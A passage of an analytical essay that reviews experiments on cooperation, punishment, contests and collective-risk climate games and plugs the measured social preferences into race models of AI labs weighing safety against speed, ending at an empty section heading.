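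Herrmann and colleagues compared the cities on two national measures. The first, civic norms, came from a survey that asked how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares. The second was an index of the rule of law, which covers things like the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law were each associated with heavier antisocial punishment. Students from countries with strong civic norms also punished free riders more, but this punishment had no clear link to the rule of law.

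If this pattern is causal, informal punishment works best where formal institutions work well, and it is a poor substitute for them. Labs or states with no common authority would then have difficulty restraining each other through informal punishment. But the data cover only 16 cities, and countries with a strong rule of law differ from the others in many ways, including wealth.

The economist Herbert Gintis noted that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also scored high on civil liberties and political rights. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* pointed out that China is an exception. It scored poorly on such measures, but students in Chengdu punished contributors less than students in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen did.

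### Why other studies find smaller differences

Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, combined 1,506 studies of cooperation between strangers in 70 societies. After adjusting for ten differences in how researchers ran the studies, they found very little variation between societies. They tested 17 hypotheses about what causes this variation, covering institutions, religion, values and ecology. Sorting the societies into cultural groups explained none of the variation.

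Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked one question of more than 50,000 people in representative samples from 125 countries. In the American version, each person could take $100 or $70, and a climate charity would get $400 if both that person and a randomly chosen compatriot took $70. Worldwide, 69 percent of people chose the smaller amount. The share ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to more than 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and the differences between countries were about four times as large as chance would produce.

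Andre and colleagues argue that the meta-analysis missed real differences because 85 percent of its studies used unrepresentative student samples, 80 percent used Western samples, and the games varied widely. This is plausible because noise from mismatched games can hide differences between countries. But their own question probably exaggerates differences in kindness. The charity gets nothing unless both people cooperate, so the choice depends heavily on trust, and two equally generous countries could behave very differently. Someone who expects 90 percent of her compatriots to cooperate should do so if she values a dollar for the climate at more than about 8 cents. If she expects only 30 percent to cooperate, that threshold rises to 25 cents.

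The stakes were also tiny. The researchers planned to pay one in ten participants in a single country, drawn from the 114 where payment was possible. Any one choice therefore had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting, and giving up $30 cost a participant less than 3 cents on average.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which trust matters less. Each of 18,411 people had 10 units of money and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double. The partner made the same choice, but each gift helped its recipient whatever the recipient chose. Average gifts ranged only from 34 percent of the money in Japan to 49 percent in Bolivia. Egyptians, who came last in the climate question, gave 41 percent, the same as the average for all 42 nations.

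The two rankings agree somewhat, but answers to the climate question explain only about 9 percent of the variation between countries in the prisoner's dilemma, so a country's rank in one game is a poor predictor of its rank in another.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Average contributions in Herrmann's cities differed by up to 12.3 tokens when people could punish each other and 6.6 when they could not, and most studies that find small differences do not allow punishment. Gächter and Weber explain differences between societies by how far people match others' contributions and how much they expect others to contribute. These two factors correctly predicted what people gave. People in different industrial societies may be about equally willing to help a stranger but expect different things from strangers and respond differently when a stranger punishes them.

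In a race model, a single figure for concern about others may therefore be roughly right for many countries. Modellers should be much more careful about assuming that sanctions that worked in Zurich or Boston would work everywhere.

### Favouring one's own nation

Romano's experiment mainly tested whether people favor their compatriots. Each participant made 12 choices, some with a partner from their own country, some with a partner from a named foreign country, and the rest with a partner whose nationality was not stated.

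People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. This favouritism was small, averaging 0.22 standard deviations. It was about as strong in private as when people expected their choices to appear online under a pseudonym, so a wish to impress compatriots does not seem to explain it. It was not related to the rule of law, religion or wealth. Differences between nations accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in favouritism among individuals.

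Most of the choices were hypothetical, but Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland according to their choices, and these people showed as much favouritism as unpaid participants. Payment had also made no difference in Britain and South Korea in an earlier experiment, *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017).

Participants seemed to favor their compatriots without being hostile to foreigners, whom they treated much like partners of unknown nationality. This is mildly reassuring, but the game gave them no way to harm anyone. They also expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected the biggest difference tended to favor compatriots the most. Some of the apparent loyalty may therefore be distrust of foreigners.

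### Americans and Chinese

Herrmann's and Romano's experiments both allow a direct comparison between Americans and Chinese.

| | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game without punishment (Boston and Chengdu) | 47% | 40% |
| Public goods game with punishment (Boston and Chengdu) | 90% | 70% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, average gift | 48% | 36% |
| Favouritism towards compatriots, in standard deviations | 0.23 | 0.38 |

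Americans cooperated more than Chinese participants in every comparison. Of the 42 nations in Romano's experiment, Americans gave the second-largest share and Chinese participants the third-smallest. But the possibility of punishment greatly increased contributions in both Boston and Chengdu, and neither group punished contributors much.

This evidence is thin. The first two rows come from students in one city in each country. The last two come from an online panel of 378 Americans and 393 Chinese, most or all of whom divided imaginary money. The Americans were also 12 years older on average, which may explain some of the gap. Chinese participants seem to have shown more favouritism, but the samples are small and there is little variation between nations overall, so it would be unwise to build a theory on the difference.

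More importantly, these numbers do not measure how Americans and Chinese treat each other. Participants in Boston and Chengdu played only with people from their own city. In Romano's experiment, Chinese participants could face a partner labelled as American, but no American knowingly faced a partner from mainland China, because it was not one of the 16 foreign countries a partner could come from.

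### From citizens to governments

Such results do not show that one government is more trustworthy than another. Romano's participants were private individuals deciding how much of a small sum to give away, and they had neither a government leader's control of an army nor a leader's accountability to voters or a party. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* takes a step towards judging governments from these results by reading them as a sign that the state itself can carry favouritism, whether it is a superpower or a fragile state.

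National averages of cooperation do not predict citizens' behavior very reliably. *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Romano, Spadaro and colleagues, 2021) tested whether societies that scored higher on cooperation and trust responded more cooperatively to the pandemic. It found no consistent evidence that they did, and got the same result in a second dataset of more than 112,000 people. The paper suggests that a public goods game may be the wrong model of a pandemic.

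Andre and colleagues found a closer match between behavior in their game and behavior in real life. Countries where more people cooperated had higher vaccination rates, donated more blood and tended to be more peaceful. But these countries were also richer, and a rich country can buy more vaccine whether or not its citizens are public-spirited.

How cooperative a country's citizens are may not predict how cooperative its government is, because leaders are not a random sample of citizens and they act on behalf of other people. Even if the average American were more generous than the average Chinese person, the US government would not necessarily be more willing than the Chinese government to slow down its AI companies.

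National favouritism could still matter in a race, because a leader who cares about compatriots has an unselfish reason to want her country to win. In the RAND example of two countries racing to AGI, when the rival country holds back, an official who wants nothing for herself will do the same only if she gives a foreigner's loss more than a third of the weight she gives a compatriot's gain.

Most of Romano's participants would probably pass that test, since they gave foreigners only somewhat less than they gave compatriots. A mild preference for one's own nation is therefore not enough to make a race inevitable. But giving to a foreigner in the experiment did not threaten anyone's security or prestige, and people could favour their own nation much more strongly when dealing with a declared rival.

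Distrust may do more damage than favouritism. When the shared cost of accelerating in the RAND example rises from 10 to 30, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a country should hold back only if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will too. If leaders, like Romano's participants, tend to expect less cooperation from foreigners, even a slight bias could start a race that neither country wants, for example by lowering a government's confidence from 70 to 65 percent.

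## Do people still cooperate when the game is a race or a shared catastrophe?

An AI race has a prize that one competitor can take from the rest, and most race models add a disaster in which a player could lose everything. Ordinary public goods games have neither feature, and experimenters have mostly studied the two separately. In contests for a prize, people usually compete harder than purely selfish players would. When they face a common disaster, they cooperate fairly often, but only if they know how much cooperation is needed to prevent it.

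### Spending too much to win

The usual experiment is the contest described earlier, in which each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews experiments on this "lottery contest" and two related contests. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins and the losers still pay. In a rank-order tournament, the player with the highest sum of effort and luck wins.

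In theory, two selfish players in a lottery contest each spend a quarter of the prize, but real players spend more. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) compared 30 experiments and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess over the selfish prediction was 72 percent, and in the 28 experiments it ranged from 10 to 256 percent. A few aggressive players don't account for this. In one experiment that Sheremeta (2018) uses as a typical case in *Experimental Research on Contests*, almost 80 percent of participants spent more than predicted.

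With an excess of 72 percent, two players competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 43 instead of 25 and expect a profit of 7 instead of 25. Four players with the same excess would spend 129 in total and lose money on average. Participants in several of the experiments did lose money on average.

The excess also grows with the number of players. Lim and his coauthors ran contests with two, four and nine players, and the last two columns below show their results as shares of the prize.

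| Players | Selfish prediction for each | Excess | Actual spending by each | Actual spending by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 33% | 65% |
| 4 | 19% | 61% | 30% | 121% |
| 9 | 10% | 230% | 33% | 293% |

Selfish players should spend less when they have more rivals, because each player has a smaller chance of winning. These participants kept spending about a third of the prize no matter how many rivals they had. If labs behaved the same way, a model that assumes selfish players would badly underestimate the effort in a crowded race.

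People don't overspend in every kind of contest, however. In rank-order tournaments, their average effort is close to what theory predicts for selfish players. The simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model is effectively a rank-order tournament. The team with the highest sum of skill and recklessness wins, and no team knows its own skill in advance, so skill acts like luck. The tournament evidence suggests that people in that position would race about as hard as selfish teams.

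### Rivalry, the pleasure of winning, or mistakes

Kindness can't explain overspending, because each extra unit a player spends lowers the rival's chance of winning. In sharing games, people who are ahead typically value the other person's money 30 to 40 percent as much as their own. Two players who valued each other's money at 40 percent would spend only 15 each in a contest for 100. To reach 43 through rivalry alone, each would have to subtract 72 percent of the other's payoff from their own.

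Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, investigated whether spite of this kind drives contest spending. They show that fairness could in theory produce overspending too, since a player who hates ending up behind has an extra reason to avoid losing. But the effect would be small. If two players disliked being behind and being ahead as much as the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, each would spend about 27 instead of 25. Sheremeta counts Herrmann and Orzen's work among several studies that link overspending to spite or to a dislike of inequality. In another of these, by Mago and her coauthors, 67 percent of participants behaved as if they valued earning more than their rivals, apart from the money itself.

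People may also enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this by having groups of four compete for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds and then asking them to compete for a prize of zero, where they still had to pay whatever they spent. More than 40 percent spent something anyway, and they tended to have spent more than the others when the prize was real. This suggests that some people value winning itself, but some participants may have paid because the experimenter seemed to expect it. Confusion could also explain why the same people spent more in both contests, since people who misunderstand one contest probably misunderstand the next.

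Another of Sheremeta's experiments suggests that mistakes are an important cause of overspending. Groups of four again competed for 120, which should lead selfish players to spend 22.5 each. Some participants had 60 tokens available and others had 40, so choosing at random would lead them to spend 30 and 20 on average. They spent 29.3 and 21.0, which means the overspending disappeared among those with 40 tokens. This doesn't prove that participants chose at random, because having more money may make people spend it more freely.

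Confusion inflates apparent generosity in public goods games and apparent rivalry in contests. A selfish player would give nothing in a public goods game, so any random mistake means giving something. In a contest she would spend a small part of what she has, so most random mistakes mean spending too much. Anyone who discounts generosity in public goods games because participants were confused should discount rivalry in contests too.

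The rules of the contest also matter, because players spend less when they divide the prize in proportion to their spending than when one of them takes it all. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, found that players in winner-take-all contests together usually spent more than the prize was worth when they saw only their own earnings. Seeing what rivals had spent and earned lowered spending in these contests but raised it in contests where players shared the prize.

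Sheremeta reports that when two contestants can communicate, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. People set on beating each other would have no reason to make such a deal. Players also spend less in a contest if they are playing a public goods game at the same time. Rivalry in these experiments therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, which race models miss if they give players a fixed dislike of their rivals.

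### Leaders and laggards in patent races

A lottery contest ends after one decision, but labs compete for years and can see roughly who is ahead. Economists have modelled this kind of competition as a patent race, in which firms invest step by step until one reaches the goal. In the main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

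Daniel Zizzo tested that model with real players in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002) and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind. The race did not become a monopoly as the gap widened, and the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Tied players did invest more near the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed.

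Later experiments fit the theory somewhat better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players made the most effort when tied. Sheremeta reports that effort falls as one player pulls further ahead, and that weaker players tend to cut back against a stronger one. If labs behave the same way, a race between them would be most intense when it was close, and a lab that fell far behind might reduce its effort.

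A lab that was losing a race could spend less and also take more risks. In patent race experiments, participants who fall behind can only change how much they invest, whereas a lab can also cut its safety work. In other contest experiments, people often take bigger gambles when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes everything.

### An experiment on the AI race itself

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) is the most direct test of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, 44 percent of whom were from South Africa. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

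In every round, both companies chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The companies also earned money each round. Each cell of the payoff table lists the player's own payoff first.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied companies split it. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the participant's group. In the 60 percent group, a company that chose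 Unsafe in half its rounds would face a 30 percent risk. Both players could see all moves, earnings, positions and risks so far.

The next table shows what a player could expect from choosing the same action in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both always Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
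|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, players who had to pick one action for the whole race would be in a stag hunt, and purely selfish players who trusted each other could earn 59 each.

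Participants could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, and runs only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. That player's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. Choosing Unsafe once is therefore very tempting if the rival won't respond. But that temptation doesn't explain why participants chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds, when two players who always did so could expect only 7 each.

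Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would behave more safely under a maximum risk of 90 percent than under 60 percent. They found no difference. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant link. After seeing these results, they added the groups with a 10 percent maximum. Those participants chose Unsafe significantly more often, but the difference was modest given how much lower the risk was.

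Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of their models, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. This resembles conditional cooperation, but selfish players also have a reason to respond this way, because a company that stays safe while its rival speeds up will lose the prize.

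Even this finding depends on the statistical method. Some pairs may be reckless throughout, in which case one player's last move predicts the other's next move even if neither is responding to the other. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for differences between pairs. In that analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

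The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only after a round in which both players had been safe, and this association was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. In that model, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57 percent chance when one step behind. After choosing Unsafe, players were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causation.

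The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of selfishness, which is that a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. An Unsafe player who wins does deprive the rival of the prize, but so does the winner of any race. Two Unsafe players also earn more per round than two Safe ones, so considerate players might both choose Unsafe when the risk is low. Players may choose Safe because they fear a setback themselves, or Unsafe because they fear losing, so their choices don't show whether people would slow down to protect others from a disaster.

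In August 2026, Fernández Domingos, Han and others compared these participants with seven AI language models playing the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the models had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices responded differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to falling behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human participants here, although the results might matter to labs that delegate decisions to AI systems.

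### A disaster that everyone shares

Research on climate change provides better evidence about shared danger. *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Manfred Milinski and colleagues, 2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in at least €120 by the end, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, there was a fixed chance that all six would lose it.

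An equal share of the target was €20, half of each student's money. The table compares paying that share with what selfish students could expect if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of disaster if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

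With a 90 percent chance of disaster, the game was a six-player stag hunt, and even a selfish student could have reason to pay. If the other five each paid €20, she would do best to pay €20 too, because paying nothing would leave her with €40 and only a 10 percent chance of keeping it. But if nobody else paid, she could not reach the target alone and would do best to pay nothing.

Half of these groups still missed the target, though only narrowly. Their members had paid in most of the money needed but faced a 90 percent chance of losing what they had kept. Indifference to other people can't be the main reason, since even a selfish person would have wanted the group to succeed. It seems more likely that some students gave less, hoping others would make up the difference. Labs that all feared a catastrophe could fail in a similar way if each did a little less than its share of safety work.

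If the groups facing a 10 percent chance of disaster cared only about money, they were right to miss the target, because paying €20 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing €40 is a bad bargain. This doesn't mean that people would ignore a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, because participants could lose only the money they had been given. Paying €20 is worthwhile when the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss exceeds €20, which requires a chance above 50 percent if the loss is €40, but only above 5 percent if it is €400.

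### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), examined what happens when people don't. Groups of ten could propose a target and make pledges before contributing. Some groups knew both how much was needed to prevent a disaster and how much the disaster would cost them. Others were uncertain about one or both.

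Uncertainty about the cost of the disaster made little difference, and most groups still avoided it, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Groups often agreed on ambitious targets, then contributed far too little to meet them.

A simplified version of their game shows why. Suppose ten players will each lose €15 unless the group contributes 150 chips. Each player can buy ten chips cheaply and more for €1 each. If the group has 149 chips, one more costs €1 and saves its buyer €15, so even a selfish player will buy it. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely. One more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer and €1.50 to the whole group. A selfish player won't buy it even though the group would gain, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma rather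 than a stag hunt.

Selfishness matters much more here than in Milinski's game. To buy a chip, a player would have to value each of the other nine players' money at about 63 percent of her own. Few people value others' money that highly in sharing games. Narrowing the range would help, because each chip would then remove more of the danger. In this version, selfish players would be willing to buy chips if the range was narrower than 15, and players who valued the others' money at 35 percent of their own would be willing to buy them for any range up to about 62.

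In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in practice. Groups often avoided disaster when the range of possible tipping points was narrow, but almost never did when it was wide. The change came roughly where theory predicts it for selfish players. If participants had cared about each other as much as people do in sharing games, cooperation should have survived much more uncertainty. Kindness seems to have had little effect once each person's contribution made only a small difference to the danger.

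This is bad news for cooperation between AI labs, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace each other stay exactly at the safety threshold, which they can do only if they know where it is. A lab that doesn't know may tell itself that one more release, or one less week of testing, will hardly change the odds of a catastrophe.

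A severe enough disaster would again give selfish players a reason to be cautious. With a range of 100 chips, a selfish player would pay €1 for a chip if the disaster cost her more than €100. An executive who expects to die in an AI catastrophe might well be in that position, but a company that can lose no more than its own value might not be.

### Which game is most like AI development?

Each of these experiments leaves out something important.

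| Feature of AI development | Public goods game | Lottery contest | AI race experiment | Collective-risk game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing first brings a large prize | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One player's recklessness can ruin the others | No | No | No | Yes, by making the group miss its target |
| A disaster can wipe out a player's own earnings | No | No | Yes, for a winner or a tied player | Yes |
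| Nobody knows how much caution is enough | No | No | No, players see their risk | Only in Barrett and Dannenberg's version |
| Players can respond to each other's moves | Usually | In repeated contests | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knows when the game will end | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | No |
| People outside the game are harmed | No | No | No | No |

The collective-risk game with an uncertain threshold most resembles an AI race, even though it has no prize. An AI race is dangerous because it could end in disaster for everyone, and nobody knows where the threshold for disaster lies. A contest without those two features would only waste money. The AI race experiment matches just as many features in the table, but its setback hurts only the player who suffers it, while most people worry about the race because it could hurt everyone.

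The collective-risk game is also too optimistic in one respect. Contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a free rider. If any one lab can cause a catastrophe, extra care by the others does not cancel out its recklessness. Economists call this a weakest-link game, because the least careful player determines the result for everyone. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested such games in 1990. Most pairs who kept playing together learned to reach the best outcome for both, but groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the worst one. Nobody gained by being the weakest link, but players feared that somebody else would be. The number of labs may therefore matter as much as how selfish they are.

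A prize would presumably make cooperation harder, since a player who held back would risk losing the race as well as the money spent on caution. The size of that effect is hard to estimate from separate experiments, particularly because people compete less fiercely in a contest when they are also playing a public goods game. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could measure it with a small change. If either company's setback wiped out both companies' earnings, participants would have to choose between winning and protecting each other.

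## What happens when measured preferences are put into a race model?

None of the experiments above combines a prize for the winner with a disaster that ruins everyone. A model can combine them, using the preferences that people showed in simpler games. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suits this purpose because it represents a team's attitude toward its rivals with a single number, its enmity e. When nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of skill relative to recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues do not derive enmity from social preferences, so the calculations below are extensions of their model, not results from their paper. They set μ to 1 unless stated otherwise.

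### Turning kindness into enmity

Suppose teams care only about winning, so enmity, e, is 1. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if a rival wins safely or there is a disaster. Now let each team also give a weight of a to every rival's payoff. A team's own safe win is still worth 1 to it, because its rivals get nothing, and a disaster is still worth 0. But a rival's safe win is now worth a to the team, because the rival gets 1. Enmity is the gap between the value a team places on its own success and on a rival's, so it falls from 1 to 1 − a.

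| Weight on each rival's payoff (a) | Enmity | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 60% | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Two teams take every precaution once each values the other's payoff half as much as its own. Five teams need a weight of 0.8, and n teams need 1 − 1/n. The required weight rises because a team's own recklessness can harm it only if it wins. With five teams, each wins one time in five instead of one in two, but a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by just as much as it does with two teams.

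As before, the zero for two teams at an enmity of 0.5 holds only if nobody knows how capable either team is.

The first row of the table shows spite, a willingness to give up money to hurt others, which Fehr and Charness (2024) also count as a social preference. Spite raises enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case, but the same reasoning gives the equilibrium.

### How much people care about someone who is ahead

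People who are ahead in sharing experiments often give others' money a weight of 0.3 to 0.4, which is not far below the required 0.5. But a team that has just lost the race is behind, and people who are behind care much less about others' money.

In the model used by *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018), a person's utility is a weighted average of her own payoff and another person's. She gives the other person's payoff a weight of h when she is ahead and b when she is behind. The paper estimated both weights for the Swiss students described earlier. With these weights, winning a two-team race is worth 1 − h to her, losing is worth b, and a disaster is worth nothing. Her enmity is one minus the value of losing divided by the value of winning, or 1 − b/(1 − h).

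For the strongly altruistic students, h is 0.463 and b is 0.159, so enmity is about 0.70. Their kindness when ahead helps a little because it makes winning less attractive, but two such teams would still face a 29 percent chance of disaster.

*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) gives gloomier estimates of people's weights, based mainly on the ultimatum game. In the version of the model that Levine applied to other games, 28 percent of people are altruists with a coefficient of 0.29, 52 percent are slightly spiteful at −0.22, and 20 percent are extremely spiteful at −0.9, for an average of −0.21.

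The table shows the results of using these estimates in a model of a race between two identical teams. The last row uses −0.72, the weight that would be needed if rivalry alone were to explain typical overspending in contests.

| Both teams are like | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish players | 1.00 | 50% |
| Strongly altruistic Swiss students (about 40% of the sample) | 0.70 | 29% |
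| Moderately altruistic Swiss students (47%) | 0.93 | 46% |
| Swiss students who resent being behind (12%) | 1.44 | 65% |
| The average Swiss student | 0.89 | 44% |
| The average player in the ultimatum game estimates | 1.21 | 59% |
| Rivals in a typical contest experiment | 1.72 | 71% |

Replacing selfish players with average Swiss students lowers the danger only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent. Using preferences from the other two sources raises it, but those sources probably exaggerate spite, one because of anger at unfair offers and the other because of mistakes. The Swiss figures come from simple choices between two divisions of money, so they are a better guide to how people feel about a rival who has done them no harm, though a rival in an AI race may have harmed them.

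Real rivals would also differ from each other. If a strongly altruistic team faces a resentful one, the model gives a safety level of 57 percent for the altruistic team and 45 percent for the resentful one. The chance of disaster is about 50 percent, the same as for two selfish teams. The altruistic team would have chosen 71 percent against a team like itself, but it cuts its safety here because losing to a more reckless rival is worse.

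The weights can also change. Only 9 of the 19 students whom Bruhin and his coauthors classed as resentful in February were still in that group in May. Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2013), in *Facing Your Opponents*, found that people wasted less effort in a contest when they could see photographs of their opponents. In Levine's model, the weight a player gives to another player's money depends on what they believe about that player. An altruist gives a weight of 0.29 to the money of someone they know is an altruist, but about −0.08 to the money of someone they know is spiteful. Two altruists who mistook each other for spiteful players would face a 54 percent chance of disaster, compared with 30 percent if they knew they were both altruists.

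### Why a dislike of inequality can backfire

Much of the evidence for kindness comes from people's dislike of unequal outcomes. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player loses α for each unit she is behind another player (envy) and β for each unit she is ahead (guilt). Suppose labs A and B face the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and α and β are both 0.6.

If both labs are careful, they get 3 each, with no inequality to dislike. A lab that rushes against a careful rival gets 5 but is 5 ahead, so it values the outcome at 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. The careful rival gets 0 and is 5 behind, so it values the outcome at −3. If both rush, they get 1 each.

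| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will be careful, being careful is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) to A and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Being careful is at least as good for A as rushing only if p is at least 80 percent.

A wants to match a careful rival only if its guilt is at least 0.4. Envy makes being exploited more painful, so A needs more confidence that the rival will be careful before being careful itself. With guilt of 0.6, A would need 50 percent confidence if it had no envy, 86 percent with envy of 1, and 95 percent with envy of 4.

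Those last two cases matter because of the numbers Fehr and Schmidt originally proposed. They gave 40 percent of people guilt of 0.6 and assumed that nobody's envy is weaker than their guilt (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*). Those 40 percent must therefore have envy of 1 or 4, the only values on the list that are high enough. If two strangers from this population met, each would know they had at most a 40 percent chance of facing someone willing to cooperate. That is far below 86 percent, so both would defect. Real strangers cooperate more often than this, which suggests that they are too optimistic about each other or that the model leaves out some of their reasons for cooperating.

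The December 2022 version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is larger than the one used for the earlier figures, with 289 estimates from 40 articles. In it, average envy is 0.47 and average guilt is 0.33, and the guilt figure is still too low to produce a stag hunt.

In a winner-take-all race, the same preferences make disaster more likely. Winning is worth 1 − β, losing is worth −α and a disaster is worth 0, so enmity is 1 + α/(1 − β). Average envy and guilt give an enmity of 1.70 and a 71 percent chance of disaster for two teams. The players with weights of 0.6 for both, who could have trusted each other in the dilemma, have an enmity of 2.5 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. One team wins the race unless there is a disaster, so disaster is the only equal outcome, whereas the dilemma also offers mutual care, an equal outcome that both players like.

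The experiments measured how people feel about small sums of money, with nobody's survival at stake, so they aren't evidence that fair-minded people would rather die than come second. But the calculation shows that people being fairer than the models assume is not enough reason to expect safer races. For that, a race model would also have to let the players share the prize.

### A selfish wish to survive

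The payoffs so far treat losing the race and dying in a disaster as equally bad, which might be true for a company but not for the people who run it. We can correct this by assuming that a team also cares about avoiding disaster, whoever wins, and gives this a weight w relative to winning. A team with w = 1 values avoiding disaster as much as it values winning.

A team now values its own safe success at 1 + w, a rival's safe success at 1 − e + w, and a disaster at 0. Dividing by 1 + w puts these values back on Armstrong's scale, where a team's own success is worth 1, and gives an enmity of e/(1 + w). With e = 1, two teams take every precaution when w = 1 (an enmity of 0.5), and five teams do when w = 4 (an enmity of 0.2).

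This is the same improvement that a weight of 0.5 on rivals' payoffs (0.8 for five teams) would bring, and it requires no kindness. An executive who cares about nobody else but values her own life as much as beating her competitor has a w of 1. Concern for survival can also outweigh resentment. Two teams with the average person's envy and guilt, and an enmity of 1.70, would take every precaution if each valued survival 2.4 times as much as the prize.

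Concern for the public works in the same way, and even a little concern for each person can have a large effect because the public is large. Bruhin's moderately altruistic students would pay about 7 cents to give a dollar to someone better off than themselves. Suppose a team gives that weight to every person who would die in a disaster, and that each of those people values living as much as the team values winning. Fifteen deaths would then be enough to bring w above 1. This assumes that concern adds up from person to person, which experiments with two people cannot show. Still, it suggests that leaving a lab's feelings about its rivals out of a model is a smaller error than leaving out its concern for everyone else, including its own staff.

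### Altruists who distrust each other

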